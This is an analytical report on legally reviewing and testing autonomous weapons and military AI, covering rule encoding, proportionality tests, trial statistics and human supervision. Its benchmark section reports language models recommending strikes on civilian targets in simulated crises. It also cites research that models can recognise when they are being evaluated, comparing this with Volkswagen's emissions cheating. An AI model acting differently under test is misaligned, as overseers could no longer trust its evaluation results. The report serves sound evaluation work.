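Defeasible logic keeps the layers separate and ranks them:

1. If a person is a civilian, attacking them is forbidden.
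2. If a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, attacking them is permitted.
3. If a person is wounded and defenceless, attacking them is forbidden.

The third rule outranks the second, which outranks the first. The words "forbidden" and "permitted" come from deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Temporal logic can express that a munition dived after an abort order, but deontic logic can also express what the army must do next, such as report and investigate the strike.

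Catala, a programming language for legislation that French researchers introduced in 2021, lets a programmer write a general rule and attach exceptions to it. If one exception applies, the program uses it. If none does, the program uses the general rule, or reports a gap if that rule's own condition is false. If two exceptions apply and nobody has ranked them, the program reports a conflict, which Heydari and Leowald interpret as a sign that the statute is ambiguous and a person has to resolve it. For instance, a programmer who attached "taking a direct part" and "wounded" as unranked exceptions would get a conflict for a wounded fighter and would have to ask a lawyer which prevails. In practice, Catala has helped to uncover an error in the software that France's family benefits agency used to calculate payments.

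Duties can also conflict without either being an exception to the other. A car behind a broken-down vehicle can't both stay in its lane and make progress. *Formal methods to comply with rules* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) describes ranking the rules of the road, for example by putting distance from pedestrians above staying in lane. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, 2026) built a planner that follows such a ranking when it can't satisfy every rule, and tested it in numerical experiments. In their example, any path that avoids a collision ranks above one that doesn't. The best path passes the broken-down vehicle and returns to its lane, and it ranks above a path that gets further but stays in the wrong lane.

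The planner compresses the ranking into a single number. In a simplified version with three rules, each violation gets a whole-number score from 0 to 15. The planner multiplies the score for the most important rule by 256 and the score for the next by 16, then adds all three. The worst violations of both lower rules add up to 15 × 16 + 15, or 255, which is less than the 256 for the smallest violation of the top rule.

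Ranking rules in strict priority works for lane-keeping but not for proportionality. If an army ranked avoiding civilian harm above military advantage, the software would give up any military advantage to avoid a single expected civilian death. If it ranked military advantage first, the software would accept any number of civilian deaths for a tiny gain. The law allows neither, so a program that applies proportionality must specify how much expected civilian harm a given military advantage can justify.

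### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described the ethical governor, the best-known early attempt to put the laws of war into software. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that researchers generally credit Arkin's team with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. Arkin hoped that robots with a governor would behave better than soldiers, who can lose their restraint under the stress of combat.

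The governor was a separate module between the targeting software and the weapon, much like the munition's monitor. When a command involved lethal force, the governor gathered evidence about the situation in logical form and compared it with prohibitions and obligations drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. The team built a prototype and ran it in simulation. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor withheld permission to fire because attacking the site was prohibited.

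On a real mission, the aircraft would first have to identify the place as a cemetery and the people as fighters. The main technical objection in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that somebody or something has to classify the situation before any coded rule can apply. Arkin's team also wanted the governor to keep force proportional, but *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concludes that no known ethical governor could make the inferences needed to judge proportionality.

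In 2017 Shim and Arkin built the next version of the governor to monitor conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. They kept the basic architecture but replaced the constraints with a rule-based system. The design outlasted the claim that it could apply the laws of war, perhaps because a separate module that can block an action is useful wherever engineers can state the rules and reliably detect the facts.

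### A separate module for each legal test

In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) go further than Arkin in separating the facts from the legal tests. They start from the steps NATO commanders follow when choosing targets, and divide the work among 13 modules with set inputs and outputs. Some modules list the available attacks (combinations of target, weapon and delivery method), predict the results of each, and score those results. Other modules apply legal tests to the scores. The system ranks the attacks that pass every test by military advantage, and doesn't attack if none pass.

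This structure lets testers give one module chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected answer. An army can also use one module without the others, for instance to advise a commander on proportionality. After a strike goes wrong, investigators can see whether the prediction, the score or the legal test was at fault. For that reason, Zurek and colleagues want explicit rules in the legal modules, even if the modules that supply them with facts use machine learning.

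The distinction module removes attacks aimed at civilians and other protected people or objects. The paper assumes that this module works, but notes that it would need sophisticated recognition of objects and situations. According to the paper, modules that tell military aircraft from civilian ones should be feasible soon, but recognising direct participation in hostilities is much harder.

For proportionality, Kwik and colleagues had already written the test as a ratio in 2022:

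*IH* / *MA* ≤ *p*

*IH* is the expected incidental harm, *MA* is the expected military advantage, and *p* is the highest ratio of *IH* to *MA* that the system accepts. Both expected scores are probability-weighted averages over the possible results. This gives "expected" harm a specific meaning, which Article 51 leaves open.

The 2023 paper restates the test using a score for the wellbeing of civilians, *Civ*, which falls as harm rises. It prints the condition for passing as *MA* ≤ *p* × *Civ*, which wrongly puts an upper limit on military advantage (*MA*). If *p* is 2 and *Civ* is 5, an attack with a military advantage of 8 passes and one with an advantage of 80 fails, although both do the same harm. This is probably a slip, because the paper describes the test correctly in words. A model checker could prove that a system follows the printed formula in every state, yet the system would still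 reject the attacks with the best justification. A simple test could catch the error by raising the advantage, leaving the harm unchanged, and checking that a permitted attack doesn't become forbidden.

The test for minimising harm has a different problem, which is that it selects the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage rather than the least harm. Given one attack that would kill two people for an advantage of 10 and another that would kill ten for an advantage of 100, it selects the second. Kwik and colleagues correctly reason that commanders may reject a precaution that sacrifices too much advantage, but it is less clear that choosing an attack that kills five times as many people is consistent with a duty to minimise harm to civilians.

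Someone also has to supply *p* and the scores. For the enemy headquarters in Statman's experiment, even the middle half of the officers would need values of *p* that differ nearly sevenfold. The scores could come from a formula, or from a model trained on scores people have given to possible results. Zurek and colleagues accept that human judgement shapes the scores either way, and call scoring harm and advantage the key technical and moral challenge. They have proposed a framework and report testing some of the formulas in separate work, but they haven't built a targeting system.

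### Proposals for machine-checked law in 2026

Writing these rules by hand takes lawyers and engineers a long time, so Heydari and Leowald propose in *Closing the Loop* that a language model write the first draft. The model would translate legal texts into a version of Catala extended with obligations, permissions, prohibitions and dates. A small, separate program would check the translation and either accept it or return the errors for another attempt. The results of these checks would also serve as rewards for training the model.

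One example is the German rule for calculating deadlines. If a letter that arrives on 31 January starts a period of one month, the period ends on the last day of February, because there is no 31 February. If that day falls on a weekend or public holiday, the deadline moves to the next working day. In 2026, 28 February is a Saturday, so the deadline is Monday 2 March. To prove that no deadline ever falls before the event that triggers it, the checker uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to look for a case where one does. If no such case exists, the property holds for every date. Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample. A program that wrongly added two months would also have this property, so the usefulness of the proof depends on which properties people think to check.

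Their example from US constitutional law is closer to proportionality. To decide whether Congress may regulate an activity because of its effect on trade between states, courts consider five factors, including whether the activity is economic. The checker ensures that the argument covers all five in the right order, with a written justification for each. A language model supplies the answers, such as "yes, this is economic", and lawyers have to judge whether they are persuasive. As with *listed* in the munition's rule, the checker draws valid conclusions from these answers whether or not they are true.

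Catala and solvers already exist, but the extended language, its checker and the training method are proposals that Heydari and Leowald have not yet benchmarked against other legal AI. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, wrote Catala code for French tax law, and 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid. Current models would probably do better, but syntactically valid code can still express the wrong rule. Heydari and Leowald call this difference between the law and its translation the specification gap.

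*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), published in November, proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which deals with the authority behind a machine's actions. It would register every AI system and tie it to an identified person or organisation that is legally responsible for it. Each system would carry a cryptographically protected digital legal document, and software would check the system's actions against it as they happened. The document could incorporate the laws in force at that moment, and the responsible person could revoke the system's authority. The proposal covers autonomous weapons and treats a mission plan as one of these documents. For the munition, the plan could contain the three listed radars, the square, the half hour and the name of the officer who authorised the flight.

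Blycha and colleagues describe two of the underlying protocols as published and open source. The architecture as a whole is still a proposal, and they list its formal specification, the threats it must withstand and its empirical validation as open questions. Revoking a munition's authority in flight needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. An automatic legal update that changes what the munition may strike would also leave it untested under its new rules, so the army would have to repeat at least some of the trials before the next launch.

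## Building the test suite and deciding how many trials are enough

Only trials can show how often the munition's recogniser is wrong. Before the trials start, testers have to decide which situations the munition will face, what it should do in each one, and how many trials without a mistake would be convincing.

### Choosing the cases

Some cases come directly from the legal elements. For each row of the traceability matrix, testers can write a pair of cases that differ in one fact, such as a radar just inside the square and the same radar just outside it. If the munition treats the two differently, the testers can attribute the difference to that fact, whereas two unrelated scenes would leave several possible explanations.

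Other cases come from the conditions in which the army expects to fight. To estimate an error rate, testers should match the mix of vehicles in the area. If one vehicle in 500 there is a mobile crane, about one in 500 in the trials should be too. This gives testers too few cranes to learn much about them, so they also need a set of difficult vehicles, and they should report the two results separately. Suppose the recogniser mistakes 3 of 100 cranes for radars and none of 900 ordinary trucks. The pooled error rate is 0.3%, but in an area with one crane per 500 vehicles it would be about 0.006%.

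The team that tries to fool the recogniser should also try to make the munition hit a bus, because an enemy might provoke such a strike to photograph the result. An average error rate is a poor guide to this risk because the enemy chooses the conditions. If one arrangement of sheet metal and a cheap transmitter makes the munition dive at a bus, the enemy will use it again. One failure that testers can reproduce is therefore enough to require a fix or a restriction, however well the other trials went.

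### Turning a UNIDIR scenario into a test case

An army can take some of its scenarios from *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), which describes fictional military situations in which a state might use lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The three work at UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, and they consulted experts including Damian Copeland. The volume on war between states has 29 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and another volume covers war against an armed group.

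Each scenario has a narrative, a mission, a list of targets, several ways of using an autonomous weapon, and questions about IHL, but no answers to them. Persi Paoli and colleagues left the scenarios incomplete so that each state can add its own weapon, doctrine and rules of engagement. They ask users to record whatever they add, because otherwise nobody can compare two states' results.

In scenario Land-102, a supply convoy approaches a canal bridge at night. It includes two military cargo trucks, two armoured vehicles and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One of the commercial vehicles carries specialised munitions or air-defence parts, but nobody knows which one. Civilian cars are using the same road, and cloud will soon degrade the sensors. The attackers may engage only positively identified military objectives, and they want to strike before the convoy reaches a more populated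 area.

The radar-hunting munition could not attack most of this convoy, since cargo trucks and armoured vehicles aren't on its list. The army might therefore add a listed radar, record the addition, and write cases like these:

| What the munition meets | Expected result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A listed radar with matching shape and emissions, and no civilian traffic nearby | It may dive | The target is military by nature, and the commander's assessment assumed an empty road |
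| A commercial truck whose emissions suggest a military load but whose shape isn't on the list | It keeps searching | The evidence doesn't positively identify a listed target |
| The listed radar, but a bus pulls up beside it on the bridge and testers send the recall signal | It breaks off within two seconds | The commander's assessment no longer holds |
| The listed radar, but cloud hides its outline | It keeps searching | One of the two matches is missing |

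The first case catches a munition that never dives. In the second, the truck might be carrying air-defence parts, which would probably make it a lawful target. The correct result is still "keeps searching", because the munition had no way to detect them. Lawyers should write down the expected results and the reasons for them before anyone runs the trials, as Copeland recommends they set the standard before seeing performance data.

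Land-102 also has seven variables, such as civilian traffic and electronic interference, and each can be favourable, adverse or uncertain. That gives 3⁷, or 2,187, combinations. A simulator could run all but the contradictory ones overnight. These runs would thoroughly explore one convoy at one bridge, but it would be a mistake to count them as 2,000 separate pieces of evidence about the munition's error rate.

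### How many trials without an error

Where civilian traffic is heavy, the munition needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 for nearly all its alarms to be correct. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials produce no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want the smallest *n* that brings this chance down to 5%:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, a munition must complete 2,995 trials without an error. A munition with an error rate at or above the limit would do so at most one time in 20. Engineers call this 95% confidence. It doesn't mean that a munition that passes has a 95% chance of having an error rate below the limit, because that chance also depends on how likely this was before the trials.

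The table gives the number of trials needed to show at 95% confidence that the error rate is below each limit.

| Limit on the error rate | No errors | One error | Two errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

The army has to choose a column before it starts. Suppose it plans 29,956 trials, sees one error, and decides to continue to 47,400 in the hope of seeing no more. A munition exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. If the army keeps extending the trials after each error, the chance rises further.

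The test can also reject munitions that meet the limit. One with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 trials without an error. To have a 90% chance, it would need a rate of about 1 in 300,000. A supplier therefore has good reason to ask for a longer test that allows a few errors, and the only downside for the army is the extra time and money.

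These figures cover one set of conditions. If the army wants separate proof for ten combinations of terrain and weather, it needs ten times as many trials, or 299,560 with no errors. It could pool the results, but if only 100 of 29,956 trials were in snow, it would learn very little about how the system performs in snow.

An alternative is to restrict the weapon's use. In a 2012 article, *New capabilities in warfare*, the engineer Alan Backstrom and the military lawyer Ian Henderson argued that lawyers, engineers and operators need to work together on legal reviews of complex weapons. They wanted lawyers to learn how forces would use a weapon and to help write operating guidelines that account for its technical problems. For the munition, this might mean proving it in desert and on open farmland, which takes 59,912 trials, and prohibiting its use in the other eight conditions. Backstrom and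 Henderson also noted that secrecy can stop the three groups sharing what they know. A lawyer who knows only that the munition passed 30,000 trials, and not where they took place, can't write such a guideline.

### When 30,000 trials are really 40

The arithmetic assumes that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict the result of the next. For the false-alarm rate, a trial is one civilian vehicle passing in front of the sensors. If the munition examines 200 vehicles per flight, 150 flights give 30,000 trials, which sounds affordable. But if the test range has only 40 hired vehicles, the munition would examine each one 750 times. If the recogniser always gave the same answer for the same vehicle, the army would have only 40 independent trials. Forty trials without an error show only that the error rate is below about 7%.

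In practice, the answer will vary somewhat with angle and light. Statisticians make a rough correction for repeated trials on the same vehicle by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials per vehicle and ρ (rho) is how strongly results for the same vehicle are correlated, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. If ρ is only 0.05, the 30,000 trials count as about 780 independent ones, enough to show an error rate below roughly 1 in 260. Testers can't estimate ρ directly from a test with no errors, but they can get some idea of it by checking whether the recogniser's scores for one vehicle cluster together.

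Simulated runs have the same problem, but the large totals make it easier to miss. A simulator can generate 30,000 runs by changing the wind and the light in 100 scenes. If the scene decides the result, those runs count as only 100 trials, and seeing no failures would show only that the error rate is below about 3%. Lowering that bound would take new scenes rather than more runs of the same ones.

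### Simulation and field trials

Simulation lets testers put a crowded bus beside a radar without endangering anyone, and repeat the scene with the bus a metre further away. Its typical weakness is that a modelling error can affect every run. If the software doesn't model how a wet road reflects radar signals, all 30,000 runs will misrepresent rain in the same way.

Field trials use real sensors and weather, but they are expensive and usually take place on ranges the army knows well. A partial solution is to mount the munition's sensors on an ordinary aircraft, fly it over public roads, and record which vehicles the recogniser would have selected. A busy motorway can supply thousands of different vehicles in a day, which largely solves the problem of the 40 hired ones, but it won't supply enemy jamming, burnt-out trucks or columns of refugees.

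Field trials can also show that a simulator is wrong. Suppose 30,000 varied simulated trials produce no errors, and 300 field trials produce three. If the true error rate were 1 in 10,000, a set of 300 trials would produce three or more errors only about once in 200,000 sets, so the simulator has almost certainly missed something. Field trials are less able to confirm that a simulator is right. If the 300 field trials produce no errors, they show only that the rate is below about 1%, and the claim of 1 in 10,000 still depends on the simulator.

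The GGE on LAWS has included "realistic simulations" in its draft text on testing. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement on that part of the draft, Stop Killer Robots warned that such simulations can only indicate how "simpler, deterministic" systems will behave and can't reliably test more complex ones.

The warning is sound for a weapon whose behaviour depends on many features of its surroundings, because a simulator has to get all of those features right. Whether the weapon is deterministic is a less useful criterion. Many image recognisers are deterministic, always giving the same image the same score, but nobody can predict the score for an image they haven't tried. The warning also applies more to passes in simulation than to failures. If a simulated munition attacks a broadcast truck, testers can use a real truck on the range to find out whether the fault is in the munition or the simulator.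 Simulation is therefore much better for finding faults than for proving that a rare fault is absent.

### Scoring a weapon's readiness

Some researchers want to combine this sort of evidence into a grade. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes Autonomous Readiness Levels for commanders and test organisations. Ronald Arkin, of Georgia Tech, also designed the ethical governor. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work. It follows the stated aim of DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), which is to create benchmarks for how ethically difficult a use of autonomy is and how ready a system is for it.

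The method starts from the claim that the weapon acts ethically. Nobody can test that directly, so the researchers divide it into claims about the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI, and divide those again until they reach claims that observations can support. The weapon gets a number for each principle. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 means minimal legal compliance as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean percentage improvements on that minimum. Letters record abilities beyond what the law requires. A, for example, stands for "double intention", the principle that an attacker should actively try to reduce civilian harm and accept some sacrifice to do so.

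Three scores determine the final level. Assessors score the mission's difficulty and the weapon's capability beforehand, using documents such as the weapon's design and test records to judge its capability. The third score comes from the weapon's behaviour in many simulated variants of the mission. In the paper's example, a drone finds an enemy convoy inside a zone where it may attack, with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. Variants might move the taxi or change the convoy's route.

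Scoring difficulty separately is a good idea, because a clean record in an empty desert shouldn't count for as much as one beside a hospital. But the lawyer settles the legal question by defining what earns a 1, and the paper gives no method for doing that. The meaning of a 2 is also unclear. If the baseline is one wrong strike in 1,000, a weapon that makes one in 2,000 has half the baseline error rate, but the scheme doesn't specify how many points that earns. Arkin and colleagues have published a method and an unfinished diagram of claims, but no scores for any weapon.

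### Testing language models on the law of war

Planning staff may also use language models to suggest targets or courses of action. Researchers have tested such models on IHL in several ways, and the results depend heavily on the task.

The simplest test is whether a model refuses an unlawful request. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment with eight leading models and 322 prompts that openly sought violations, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused over 98%. These results are reassuring about users with bad intentions, but they have little bearing on a planner who doesn't know that a building has become a school, because that planner's request to strike it would not be openly unlawful.

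Another approach is to test whether models know the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. One question describes an attack that will probably cause 15 civilian casualties for a significant military advantage, and asks what the main constraint is. The correct answer is that the harm must not be excessive and the attackers must take feasible precautions. A model can answer correctly without being able to judge whether 15 casualties would be excessive. Another question is about a general's financial disclosure form, which is a reason not to read the overall score as a measure of lawful targeting.

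Johns and colleagues count every refusal as a failure because their questions are legitimate. Some models refused questions containing words such as "engage". In the 322-prompt experiment, refusal was the right answer. A model that refused everything would score zero on the first test and 100% on the second, so an army that wants a useful model has to run both.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models' decisions in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Two experts in military law annotated each scenario. The scenarios include human shields, cultural sites and military targets beside protected buildings. One score measures how often a model recommends something lawful when there is an opportunity to break the law. A separate score records whether it mentions the relevant legal constraint, which lets testers distinguish a model that misses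 a hospital from one that identifies the hospital and recommends the strike anyway.

The best commercial models mostly complied, but small models designed to run on battlefield hardware had violation rates of nearly 70%. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers withheld information or compressed the models to save memory. Making models reason explicitly before answering reduced violations. An army therefore has to test the compressed version it will install, with the same settings. Even then, 136 scenarios are too few to establish a low error rate. If a model handled all of them lawfully, and they were independent, its error rate could still be about 2%. Only 19 of the scenarios come from wars between states, and a model that handled all 19 lawfully could still have an error rate of about 15% in such wars.

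Drinkall's October 2025 benchmark also tests how models act over time. In each of its 90 simulated crises, one model played all six nations for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. These included strikes on five kinds of military target, five kinds of dual-use target such as ports, and five kinds of civilian target such as hospitals. GPT-4o averaged 1.50 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, between the averages for Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. The three models hardly differed on dual-use targets, averaging between 14.8 and 17.4 strikes.

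Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian target an expected number of casualties based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Asking each question once can't reveal such a change. But the design may have encouraged violence, since half the available actions were strikes, and the study had no human players for comparison. Gemini-2.5 struck a civilian target in 5 of its 30 simulations, which is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 35%. Each simulation involved up to 252 choices, but these aren't independent trials because one nation's strike provokes the next.

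### The case for specialised benchmarks

In *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) argues that general tests of AI are not enough for military use. A system for targeting ships needs different test cases from one for planning in a city, and commanders need to know the limits within which testers have validated each system. Callahan also calls for teams that try to trick systems into violating the law of war, and for testing throughout a system's life.

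Callahan works for Scale AI, which sells AI to the US military and develops benchmarks, so the company would benefit if armies followed this advice. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the evidence for it is mixed. Callahan cites a benchmark that Scale AI built with a Washington think tank, in which models recommended escalation more readily for the United States and Britain than for China, Russia or India. This is good evidence that context affects foreign-policy advice, but it doesn't measure compliance with IHL. Drinkall set the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and found that region had no significant effect on strikes against civilian targets. The choice of model had a much larger effect. Region did affect strikes on dual-use targets for two of the three models.

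One of Callahan's examples is a convoy of identical pickup trucks, a model that both civilians and fighters drive. Callahan would test the system on thousands of similarly ambiguous scenes to establish "an extremely high degree of confidence" that it can tell civilians from fighters. Thousands of scenes could reveal many faults, but 3,000 without an error would only support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate. If the trucks really are identical, more images won't help. Callahan would also test whether a planning model recognises when civilian harm would be excessive, but that test needs an expected answer, and experts often can't agree on one.

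### How a good score can mislead

Test scores often don't reflect disagreement about the right answers. ARMOR 2025 removed questions on which its annotators disagreed. This makes the remaining answers more reliable, but it also excludes some of the questions on which a model is most likely to need legal judgement. An army should keep such questions separately and use them to check whether the system flags its uncertainty.

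Plain labelling mistakes cause a different problem. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a set of 30,000 vehicles contains 30 wrong labels, and a perfect recogniser would appear to make about 30 errors. Testers will naturally re-examine those 30 and correct them, but they are much less likely to re-examine the passes, where a wrong label may hide a real error. Checking only the failures makes any system look better than it is. To avoid this, testers should also re-examine a random sample of passes.

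Missing cases are harder to notice, but testers can estimate how much they have missed. Suppose a survey of 5,000 vehicles in the area finds 40 types that appear exactly once. The chance that the next vehicle belongs to a type not yet in the survey is then about 40 in 5,000, or 0.8%, by a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. That is 80 times the error rate of 1 in 10,000 that the army wants to prove, so trials based on this survey can't support the claim unless the recogniser handles unfamiliar vehicles very well.

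Suppliers also learn from the test. If a supplier submits 20 versions of a recogniser, all exactly at the permitted error rate, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Its engineers may just be fixing whatever failed and trying again, without any intent to cheat. Language models can also have seen the test cases during training. Li and colleagues checked for this by giving models the beginning of a scenario and discarding the scenario if the models continued it with the historical record. They could apply a second, more sensitive check only to open models, because it requires data that companies don't release for closed ones.

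An army should base its final decision on a sealed set of cases that the supplier never sees, rather than on the fixed test suite. It should limit the number of attempts and write new cases after each attempt. The owner of the sealed set should be someone who doesn't profit if the system passes, which rules out the company that built the system.

Finally, a system may behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and switched on the full pollution controls only then. Exhaust measurements on ordinary roads helped expose the fraud in 2015. Language models can recognise a test without being programmed to. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell test transcripts from real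 ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

This makes results from artificial crises hard to interpret. A model that detects a simulation might bomb a hospital because nothing is at stake, or spare it because the model is being tested. Testers can make the scenarios more realistic, but they can also measure the system in ordinary use, as the researchers did with the Volkswagens. For planning software, an army could run the model alongside a real headquarters for several months, feed it the same reports the staff receive, and keep its recommendations from everyone involved in the operation. Lawyers could then check a random sample of the recommendations for violations, using only the information available at the time, and compare the violation rate with the test suite's rate.

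## Testing human supervision

Many legal proposals deal with machine errors by requiring a person to supervise the machine. If the munition's recogniser mistakes a broadcast truck for a radar, the operator is supposed to notice and call off the dive. Operators can fail to do this however good the recall link is, so an army has to test both the operators and the recogniser.

### What the two phrases require

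The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. Under the draft, states should ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations within a responsible chain of command, and that the people who use the weapon can anticipate and control its effects. States should also give these people training and an interface they can understand, and reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

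The list doesn't require anyone to watch the weapon in flight. States should make sure that they can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it destroys or deactivates itself, so a munition that disarms itself after 30 minutes might satisfy this item without a recall link. Much of the control in the draft comes earlier, when a commander decides where, when and against what to launch.

The US Department of Defense uses a different phrase in its Directive 3000.09, which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, including a determination that the use will be lawful, rather than manual control of the weapon. A US government paper from 2018 called "appropriate"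 a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of one weapon.

The future of the US phrase is uncertain. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo from January 2026 apparently removed the requirement, although the Congressional Research Service still described it as policy in late March. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June a Senate committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgment while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill doesn't specify what that judgment would involve, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes.

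An operator's presence does not by itself satisfy either phrase. The directive requires a design that lets operators use their judgment, but they might never use it. An operator adds nothing by approving every target without looking, or by looking carefully at an image that is ten minutes old.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects in the air and can fire at them automatically or on a crew's command. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

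The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the aircraft didn't answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The crew had about a minute to decide, believed the missile was coming at them, and fired. A British board of inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the crew's training had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. It also found that the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace because some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

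On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers caused them to fire.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the accidents as a complicated cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that crews had learned to trust the software. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq fired only a few missiles, the board added, so even a very low error rate could produce an accident. Half of the recogniser's alarms are wrong for the same reason.

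A human decided to fire at the Tornado, so a rule that only required a human decision would not have saved its crew. The opposite error, rejecting correct advice, is just as dangerous. The crew of the USS Vincennes, for example, disregarded correct data from their combat system. A test of supervision therefore has to count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

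### Four things to measure

*Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a paper by the British organisation Article 36, proposes questions for judging whether a weapon allows enough human control. They include whether a commander can know enough about where and when the weapon may strike, what the weapon reports back, and whether anyone can deactivate it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires that people overseeing a high-risk civilian system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) relates these last two powers to two conditions for effective oversight: causal power over the system, and self-control, which an exhausted operator may lack.

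For the munition, an army could turn these ideas into four tests:

| What the operator needs | Test | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Testers freeze a simulated flight and ask what the munition can strike, who is nearby and how old the image is | The operator thinks a four-minute-old image is live |
| Time | Testers compare the time an operator needs to stop an attack with the time available | The operator needs 17 seconds and has ten |
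| Authority and means | Testers stage an attack that a junior operator should stop although a superior wants it, and jam the radio in some runs | The operator asks for permission, and the munition hits before the answer comes |
| A record of catching errors | Testers plant wrong recommendations and count how many the operator rejects | The operator approves half of them |

The 17 seconds might consist of three for the video to arrive, 12 for nearly all operators to recognise a bus and press the button, and two for the munition to break off. If a dive lasts ten seconds, the operator can't save a bus that appears after the dive begins, even if the munition always meets its two-second recall requirement. The army could make the munition show its target for 20 seconds before diving. It could also accept that nobody can supervise the dive, and rely on limiting where the munition flies.

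Testers need to study how a unit operates as well as its equipment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons could technically act without an operator's approval and are semi-autonomous only because policy requires it. A unit under pressure could drop that approval with an order or a setting, as the Patriot battery's automatic mode shows.

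### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. They recruited about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

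The table gives the estimated probability that participants changed their answer after advice from the AI, depending on their background in AI.

| Measure of background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity, such as having read about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience, such as programming or using AI applications | 20% | 25% | 18% |
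| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn explain the curve by overconfidence among beginners. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know more rely on it less. If that is right, a one-hour introduction to AI might make operators more likely to accept bad advice. But the experiment compared different people and didn't train anyone, so it is weak evidence about the effects of training. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so the results at the top of the knowledge scale are uncertain. The percentages also include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure both justified and mistaken reliance on the AI.

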